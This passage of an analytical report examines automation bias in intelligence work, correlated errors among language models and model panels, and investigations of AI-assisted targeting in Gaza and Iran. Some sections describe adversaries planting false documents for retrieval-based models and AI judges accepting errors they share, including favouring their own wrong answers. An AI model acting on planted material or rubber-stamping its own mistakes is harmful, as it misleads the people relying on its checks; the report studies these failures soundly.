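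In an experiment on choosing job candidates, which Romeo and Conti also cover, Kupfer and colleagues found that reminding people of their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes made them check more. Dashboards that condensed the data heavily made them check less, though their decisions were no worse. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the things on which automation bias seems to depend, so perhaps a reminder is just a weak form of accountability.

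Making outputs easier to check is more promising. A tool could show the original picture next to the label for a detection, or link each claim in a generated report to its source passage. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that readers may click such links and check, or may take their mere presence as a sign of quality. In an earlier study of AI search, users rarely clicked the links.

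According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on the language model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they had source links or could spot inconsistencies in the explanation. But following a link, like any check against a system's inputs, tests only whether the model reported its source correctly.

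Warnings worked less well. The same review describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people judge when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly. In the Harvard experiment, too, adding the AI's stated confidence to its explanation made no detectable difference.

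An analyst can't practically write a whole assessment before reading the AI's draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adapts the forced step to longer work. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, and some had to answer a question about the plan's assumptions, a "what if" question or both before giving their final verdict. In an intelligence office, one such question might be which single report the conclusion could not be supported without. Answering it would take a few minutes and would show the analyst where to look for corroboration.

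### Training people to expect errors

The evidence for training with deliberate errors is mostly indirect. Romeo and Conti report work by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Tatasciore and Loft gave people feedback meant to match their trust to the system's reliability, but it did not help.

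*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on 27 radiologists that did the opposite of such training. Dratsch and colleagues made the supposed AI's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No group saw errors at the start, so the experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these drops.

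It does help show how far results from ordinary volunteers apply to professionals. Expertise partly protected the radiologists, and it probably does the same for imagery analysts. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly even to medical practice, and a targeting cell differs further in its training, teamwork and opponents, who are trying to deceive it.

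Knowledge of the task may help as much as lessons about AI. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors that Romeo and Conti cite, a mistaken AI system was less likely to mislead people about wounds if they had trained in treating them.

Planted errors could also be useful after training. If a detector is wrong once in 1,000 detections and an operator sees 50 a day, he will meet a real error about every 20 days. One planted error per shift would give him regular practice and let his office measure how many he catches, which it otherwise has little way of knowing. NORAD's false alarm of 1979, when someone fed a test scenario into the live system, is a reason to keep planted targets from leaving the exercise.

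### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Before AI, intelligence agencies already had methods to guard against hasty conclusions. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. An analyst using it draws a table with rival explanations across the top and evidence down the side, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in its favour.

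Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half received half a day's training in the method and had to use it. The task was to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke.

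The right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method chose it, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about 6 correct answers in each group.

The method did make people more thorough in one respect. Twenty-three of its users took account of all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the others. But only 3 of them used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 in the other group. The method has no step for base rates. Based on the experiment's figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would have chosen the Acanda tribe, which makes up 5% of the population and was actually the least likely of the four.

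Defenders of the method can fairly reply that only 5 of the 25 analysts followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. The experiment therefore tested how well the method works as analysts use it after a short course, which is arguably what an agency needs to know. The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence, but Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that didn't help with tidy evidence would help with messy evidence.

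Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the method on messier evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates criminal cases containing vague words such as "likely", along with reports from two informants that carried ratings for source and content. Participants who used the method were no more consistent than those who used no method.

Their paper also describes an experiment with Irwin in which users of the method scored two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as though they were fully independent. People did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row per report makes this mistake easy, because circular reporting gets a row for every copy. An image, the software's detection in it and a language model's summary of the detection would fill three rows, although all three came from one camera.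 Using one row for each original source would be safer.

Brief training in probability looks more promising. In a 2015 study by Mandel that the same paper cites, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had judged more probable. After a short lesson in drawing cases as a tree and counting them, 83% did. Consistency is a modest test, since a consistent analyst can still be wrong, but the lesson teaches the step that the analysis of competing hypotheses leaves out.

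### How consistently analysts rate sources

Corroboration also depends on the grades officers give to sources and reports. In the 1970s, US Army captains compared pairs of reports with different grades and, separately, estimated the likelihood of an event based on each grade. In a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or gave no clear ranking. Other early research found that people mostly picked matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests they inferred one half of the grade from the other.

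In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged the same grades twice. Their answers were steadiest for moderately mixed grades, such as A3, and least steady for grades whose two ratings matched. The researchers had expected the least stable answers to come from sharply mixed grades, such as A5 for an improbable report from an excellent source, as earlier work had found. When they rescored the earlier data with the new method, most of the original pattern disappeared, so it remains unclear which grades people read least consistently. Members of the public, few of whom had seen the scale before, gave answers broadly similar to the analysts', so familiarity with the scale may not add much.

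Analysts may also be slow to act when a source's grade changes. Two other experiments suggest that they revise their conclusions less when they have a lot of information. If that holds outside the laboratory, analysts using a platform with 179 feeds could find it harder to revise their conclusions enough after learning that one source is bad.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Skitka's pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, and the meal experiment helps to explain why. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation found the right answer 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the photograph. A reviewer who opens the same screen is in much the same position as the people who saw the AI's suggestion, although they weren't reviewing anyone's work. If the reviewer can also see that a colleague has approved the label, he has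 one more reason to agree.

A better arrangement would give the second person the original picture without the software's label or the colleague's verdict. This takes a full second reading, so an office might reserve it for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest. It protects only against errors by the software or the first reader, so a good decoy could still fool the second reader.

People's separate judgements can be valuable even when each is poor. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, used the probabilities that the 50 British analysts gave for the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the average total was over 150% in both groups. The average error was 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's figures so that they added up properly reduced it to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' figures reduced it to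 9. Adding a second analyst brought a clear improvement, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that did.

Some of that gain came simply from averaging, which pulls extreme guesses towards the middle and reduced the error by a similar amount when applied to random numbers. But averaging the analysts' figures also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers could not do, so the analysts must have known something that was hard to see in their individual answers.

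When 15 trained raters scored the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, individual raters' scores were unreliable, but averages across several raters had good to excellent reliability. A single supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, even if the supervisor has read the report carefully.

Averaging three separate judgements takes little work beyond the time three people spend making them. The gain from averaging depends on people making different mistakes. If all 50 analysts had first read the same AI draft naming the wrong tribe, many would have erred in the same direction, and averaging would not have removed those errors.

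## Tests of whether AI models make the same mistakes

Averaging the British analysts' figures worked because the analysts made different mistakes. An office that can't spare more analysts might ask a second AI model instead, since that takes seconds and costs very little. The more often the second model repeats the first one's errors, the less its agreement corroborates the first one's answers. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving both models questions with known answers.

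### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, so for each pair of models, the study looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

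When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65.

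A shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. The regression predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so on 99.9%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a buyer can't tell from the suppliers' names whether two models are independent.

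The comparison with chance probably overstates how much of the shared error is peculiar to AI. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement depends on how strongly each wrong option attracts models in general, and a common misconception would attract people too. For someone relying on the answer, this is still a shared error, like a decoy that fools every camera. A mistake in the answer key is different, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

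*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a test of 15 small models estimating quantities. Removing the doubtful 5.5% of questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Different models' errors correlated at roughly 0.64 to 0.67 after the influence of a few extreme questions was limited, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors. On two sets of questions, averaging across all 15 models hardly reduced their bias, though it would have cut the bias almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

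Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The contrast is less striking than it looks because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people sensibly forecast a 50% chance of heads for each toss in the same series, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

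All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. If three such models all raised their estimates of an attack for a warning staff, their agreement would partly reflect this bias.

### What a panel's vote is worth

A common way to summarise the dependence is to ask how many independent models a panel is worth. For $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the formula is

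$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

If the models' errors are unrelated, the panel counts as $n$ independent models, and if the errors are identical, it counts as one. With a correlation of 0.4 between errors, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent models. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9%). Nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy, about 68%, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. They would have all agreed on only about 3% of items, if all items were equally hard.

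Kohli estimates that differences in item difficulty explain only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve. A more serious caveat is that an answer counted as right only if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided those people, so some of the errors may have been defensible readings. However, a separate test, in which the models picked the better of two responses, gave nearly the same result, a panel worth 2.0 models.

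The best single model roughly equalled the panel on this test and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the best of 15 models beat their majority vote, answering 90.5% of the questions correctly against 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

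These comparisons are slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Kohli's best model on the first test, Qwen3-32B, was not the best on the second. Voting is a reasonable way to guard against having picked a poor model. The danger is that an analyst will treat nine models' votes as nine independent sources.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested much newer models, again on choosing the better of two responses. The table gives their results for 400 pairs. The open-weight models they tested, which anyone can download and run, were small.

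| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Worth in independent models | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from competing companies, but any two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Suppose each is wrong on 8% of questions. When one model is wrong, a second then repeats the mistake about 60% of the time, as it would if it copied more than half its answers from the first. Agreement from the second model therefore lowers the risk of error only from 8% to about 5%, whereas agreement from an independent model would lower it to below 1%.

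Strong models are still the better choice because, by the same reasoning, two of them would both be wrong on 5% of questions, compared with about 16% for two of the open-weight models. However, a second strong model adds little to the first.

Hossain and colleagues recommend mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding the five weak models to the six strong ones doubled the panel's value by the formula but raised the vote's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which counted ties as errors, because a panel of six can tie and a panel of eleven can't. The three strongest models alone did better than all eleven, though the mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

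A panel of AI advisers that is unanimously wrong looks the same to its user as one that is unanimously right, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

If twenty independent advisers were each right 90% of the time, at least two would disagree with the majority on about 61% of questions, even though the majority would almost always be right. An office whose models hardly ever disagree over hundreds of hard questions should therefore suspect that the models make the same mistakes.

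### Models that mark other models' work

Offices may also ask one model to check another's answer, but both models may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and counted other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the errors it shared with them. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

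In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six AI models reviewed wrong answers about medical images without being told which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how plausible each error was. Of these tests, this one is the closest to image analysis, and it suggests that rerunning the same model on a detection is a poor way to catch a misread image.

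### How the same error reaches several models

Spiro suggests that models from different companies fail alike because they learn from much the same public internet, their developers refine them with similar human feedback, and they have similar designs. His data can't separate these explanations.

A shared base model is easier to identify. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, one made by adding image reading to the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Two products with different names and interfaces could be just as closely related if both suppliers had adapted the same base model. The buyer might not find out unless the contract required the suppliers to disclose it.

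Models that look up documents before answering can also share an error they did not learn in training. If two of them retrieve the same mistaken report, both may repeat it accurately and cite it. This is circular reporting, and using two models with unrelated training would not prevent it, because the error is in the report itself.

The wording of the question can have a similar effect. A one-sided request, like the soldier's in Andrew Moore's example, can lead every model to omit the same evidence. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that one model's errors on different questions became linked when all the questions came with the same worked examples, or when the model's random choices all started from the same number. Independently drawn answers showed no such link. An office that puts every question through one template could therefore get related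 errors across a batch of answers.

However, rewording prompts does not reliably stop models from making the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared two styles of prompt and found that models given the same style were no more alike in their errors than models given different styles.

An adversary may also plant false material for machines to read. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that armed forces will attack the data that an opponent's decision-support systems learn from and analyse, and that AI makes false imagery and forged documents easier to produce. Taking in more data, especially a mix of secret reporting with commercial and public material, makes these systems more useful but also more exposed. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, observes that US military AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

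These warnings describe what an opponent could do but don't establish how often it works. If every model in a panel retrieved and accepted the same planted document on 2% of questions, the panel would be unanimously wrong on at least those questions, however many models it had. The opponent would choose the questions, so they would probably include the most important ones. Unlike a misconception learned from the internet, planted material can target a single unit or a single day, and tests on old exam questions would not reveal it.

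### Where a second model does catch errors

The strongest evidence for using second models comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. Taking the most common answer gave the right result on 11 of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. Taking the answer favoured by four models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem separately, gave 17, the maximum possible from those 12 solutions. Letting a single model score the solutions gave only 9.

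The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test had 30 problems, but the same method added about 7 points on a set of 674 olympiad problems. It added 2.6 points on graduate science questions, a gain that could be due to chance, and 2.4 points on general knowledge questions.

Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 4% of the olympiad problems, 3% of the science questions and 14% of the general knowledge questions. The models' most common answer was right on only 46% of the general knowledge questions, so at least 24% of their unanimous answers to those questions must have been wrong. The models did surprisingly badly on the science and general knowledge questions, so the exact rates for those two sets may not be reliable.

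The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference between Liu's results and the others. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that err independently will rarely give the same wrong answer. If the question is whether a picture shows a launcher, two models that are both wrong must agree. Agreement should therefore be stronger evidence when a staff asks open questions than when it asks yes-or-no questions. Open questions include what the objects are, how many there are and which way they face. But models that share a misconception or rely on the same false document can still agree on wrong details.

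Using different tools makes shared mistakes slightly less common. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On a second set of tasks, the rate was 10.1% with one language and 5.7% with two.

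The gains are also small in reviewing prose, which is closer to office work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested how well models found 43 known errors in 12 fact-checked articles. Models from a different company scored 24.4% and 23.8% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, while the same model reviewing afresh scored 20.7%. The best reviewer found 33 of the 43 errors over three attempts, so its low score must come largely from false alarms. In a software test, the different model scored 32.3% and the same model 28.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

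In one round of the research, the same-model reviewer mostly found problems with cross-references and consistency, while the different-model reviewer found overclaiming and claims that nobody could trace to a source. An intelligence office would want to catch both kinds of problem, which may be a better reason to use a second model than the small difference in scores.

A second model is much more informative when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees. In the example with an 8% error rate, two strong models would disagree on about 6% of questions, and each would be wrong on half of those. An analyst who checked only the disagreements would find about 38% of the first model's errors while reading 6% of its answers. This is efficient, provided that nobody treats the other 94% as confirmed.

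### A second opinion and new evidence

A second opinion on the same evidence can expose faulty reasoning. If a model concludes from several reports that a missile brigade is preparing to fire, another may show that an exercise would explain them equally well. But it can't detect from the same reports that the agent behind them made them up, unless he contradicted himself. Any number of models could have agreed that the mobile laboratory Curveball described would work, but it took satellite images to contradict him.

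A model can sometimes usefully check its own answers. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, focus on one claim at a time, and follow a checklist that people have written based on past failures. It can also search for a source that the earlier attempts missed, but then the benefit comes from the source, which still has to be independent of the earlier ones.

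How an office should handle a doubtful answer depends on whether the reasoning or the inputs are in doubt. If the reasoning looks weak, asking another model may be the quickest way to check it. If the inputs may be false, the time is better spent looking for a photograph or an intercept that the first model did not use. A model can still help by listing what collectors should expect to find if the claim were false.

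### Agencies that use the same model

Governments often take comfort when several agencies reach the same conclusion. In a November 2026 TIME essay, *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies crisis decision-making, warned that AI could hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, a HeadTopics article that appears to summarise the essay, says the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Many assessments could then agree while drawing on the same material, which the essay calls "synthetic consensus".

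In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that "algorithmic monoculture" among commanders, in which everyone relies on the same models, removes the differences in thinking that let people recognise what a shared model misses.

The tests support the concern but cast doubt on the most obvious remedy, having each agency buy from a different company. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. Using different suppliers would protect the agencies from a fault in one company's product, but not much from the errors that good models share.

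Keeping the evidence separate would probably help more. If the CIA gave a model its agents' reports and another agency gave the same model its intercepts, a lie by an agent would affect only the CIA's assessment. The two agencies would still share the model's mistakes of interpretation. But if both agencies' models searched one merged database, as the new platforms encourage, the agencies could lose their independence in both evidence and interpretation.

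Disagreement among people also carries information that a single machine-made figure would hide. The essay cites a May 2011 meeting at which Barack Obama's advisers assessed whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. They had seen largely the same intelligence but gave different assessments. An AI system might have merged their views into a probability of 63.7%, leaving the president unable to see which assumptions divided them. The advisers' second opinions added no new evidence, but they showed how much depended on judgement. The essay recommends building AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that presents the strongest competing explanation.

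One early test of this warning found no clear sign of it coming true. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than we would expect from people learning how events were turning out. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it compared forecasts made just three months apart. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

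## Investigations of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In war, unlike in a test of AI models, the right answer may become known only after a strike, if at all. Armed forces also rarely publish what their staff saw on screen beforehand. Most public knowledge of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officials, and much of it contradicts what their governments say.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

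In April 2024 two Israeli outlets published accounts from six intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a program that gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for others who resembled them. A second system, called Gospel in English and Habsora in Hebrew, marked buildings as targets.

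According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, enough to confirm that the target was a man, and then needed only an estimate of likely civilian deaths. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and one person working at B.'s pace could have approved all of them in about 206 hours.

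A sample of that size can measure an error rate to within a few percentage points, but it is less clear what the staff counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition when checking the sample, some of the 90% were civilians too. The figure also applied only to the score threshold in use at the time. B. said that when targets ran short, officers attacked people with lower scores, which would normally mean weaker evidence and more mistakes.

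Even at 90% accuracy, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it flagged as militants, although that is fewer than two in every thousand non-militants in Gaza.

B.'s check could catch an error only when the person wrongly marked was a woman. If half the people wrongly marked had been women, it would have cut the mistakes from 10% of the list to about 5%. But he said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and in those cases a male voice would have seemed to confirm the target. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target came home. If it followed the same phone, the score, the voice and the location would all have pointed to the wrong man.

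Agreement between Lavender and Gospel might not have been strong corroboration either. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reports that estimates from the various programs fed into Gospel. If Gospel marked a house because Lavender had marked the man who lived there, the two results would count as only one piece of evidence.

Israel's signals-intelligence service, Unit 8200, used to apply a stricter rule under which analysts had to verify each finding with at least two independent sources, according to three people familiar with the pre-war list of targets. They are cited in Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, another summary of the Washington Post investigation. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate each target. If both sets of sources are right, the army stopped applying its corroboration rule to junior suspects when the list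 grew from dozens of commanders to tens of thousands of men.

Suppose a second source would have confirmed 80% of the real militants and 5% of the people wrongly marked as militants. Requiring this confirmation for every name would have reduced the wrong names from 3,700 to 185, but also removed about 6,700 real militants from the list. If each name took an hour to check, 100 analysts working ten-hour days would have needed 37 days.

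Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time in wartime, and that the army had to accept the errors. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair reason to let software rather than a grieving soldier judge the evidence, but it doesn't justify acting on the software's judgement alone.

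### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of these claims. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They deny using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and say analysts must examine each target independently.

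In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that neither Lavender nor Gospel can be the sole basis for a target. An analyst has to investigate each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the result, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF also writes that the tools generate only intelligence that analysts could obtain without them. If so, their output cannot corroborate the sources they draw on.

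The rule, as the IDF describes it, is less strict than the old requirement of two independent sources. Analysts must check each Gospel suggestion against the material behind it, and against additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could follow this rule carefully and never look outside the system's inputs. The analyst would then notice if the software had misread a report, but probably not if a phone had changed hands.

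The Israeli military says it doesn't use AI to predict who is a militant, but this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with staff setting the threshold. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from the lecture. The officer spoke before the military made its claim, so he had no reason to support it, and three people told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores. The lecture is much weaker evidence that staff reviewed the results carelessly, because the officer also stressed that people made the final decisions.

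The evidence for the 20 seconds is the officers' own testimony. They were describing their own work, and some of what they said reflects badly on them, which makes invention less likely. But they may have found it easier to blame a machine or their superiors for deaths they had approved. They also don't entirely agree on dates. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it, mainly to save bombs. Others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that "Where's Daddy?" was tracking everyone on its lists some weeks after that. If E. is right, the bombing ended at about the time the others say unchecked use began.

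The Washington Post's investigation, based on more than a dozen interviews, gives both sides some support. An Israeli intelligence official told the paper that an analyst vets Gospel's recommendations and a senior officer then adds those that pass to the target list. This contradicts the picture of officers merely approving what a machine proposes, but both accounts could be accurate because the official was describing Gospel, while the 20-second check concerned junior militants whom Lavender had marked. The official didn't say how long the vetting took.

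Two former senior officials told the paper that reports to commanders often did not show whether information came from people or from AI. One doubted that the people preparing the reports knew. A commander who wanted to apply the old rule to such a report couldn't have told whether two statements in it had separate origins. The IDF answered that the tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

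Outsiders have tried to test the claim of haste by counting strikes. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, used the Israeli air force's own figures of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and found it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. His figures would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but 50 times as long as 20 seconds. They also cover the first four days, before the army had approved the sweeping use of Lavender, and Elliott accepts that staff had probably validated some of those targets before the war.

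Cox, a former military lawyer, objected beneath the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had relied uncritically on unnamed sources. Cox is right that the number of lawyers is weak evidence of how carefully intelligence analysts worked. Elliott concludes that the IDF correctly describes what its tools were for and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. This seems the most likely reading, though it depends on believing the officers.

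The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has moved somewhat closer to the investigations' findings. Its paper *Israel's Targeting AI* considered it unlikely that Israel was using a system as sophisticated and autonomous as early reports on Gospel described. After the Lavender reports, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that these had challenged many assumptions, and found that the number of strikes lent weight to the claim of shallow review. It added that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. It also recommended that analysts corroborate a machine's identification with another type of intelligence, such as phone signals or a human source, unless the software is close to certain, and ideally even then.

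Lavender's access logs might settle much of the dispute. If the system recorded when an officer opened a name, which underlying reports he read and when he approved it, the IDF could show whether reviews lasted longer than 20 seconds without revealing whom it had targeted. The IDF has published its procedures but no figures on review times.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US records still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy facility. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account and draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark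 surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg article in the same newspaper, covers the databases. Straight Arrow News adds details from satellite images and a CNN report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | Work on the school's separate walls and entrances appears complete |
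| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the database |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven Smart System under its old label and becomes a recommended target for the first day |

The database was the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. At least two tools that analysts use to annotate images have historically had no connection to the official targeting database. The United States therefore had the 2019 note for seven years without it reaching the people who chose the targets.

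Bloomberg's June article also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff were using images nobody had updated for seven years. Images from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the separate entrance, and perhaps the playground. If the dates are right, staff could have found reason to doubt the label by comparing it with the images they already had.

Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for speed and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Such a warning is a reason to look at the site again, even though an outdated record may still be correct and a commander who held back every target with an old record might have had few left. That review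 could have begun with the existing images.

### Why 150 data inputs did not supply the missing check

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though the officials couldn't explain why. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, so staff may have assumed that an error in one would stand out against the others.

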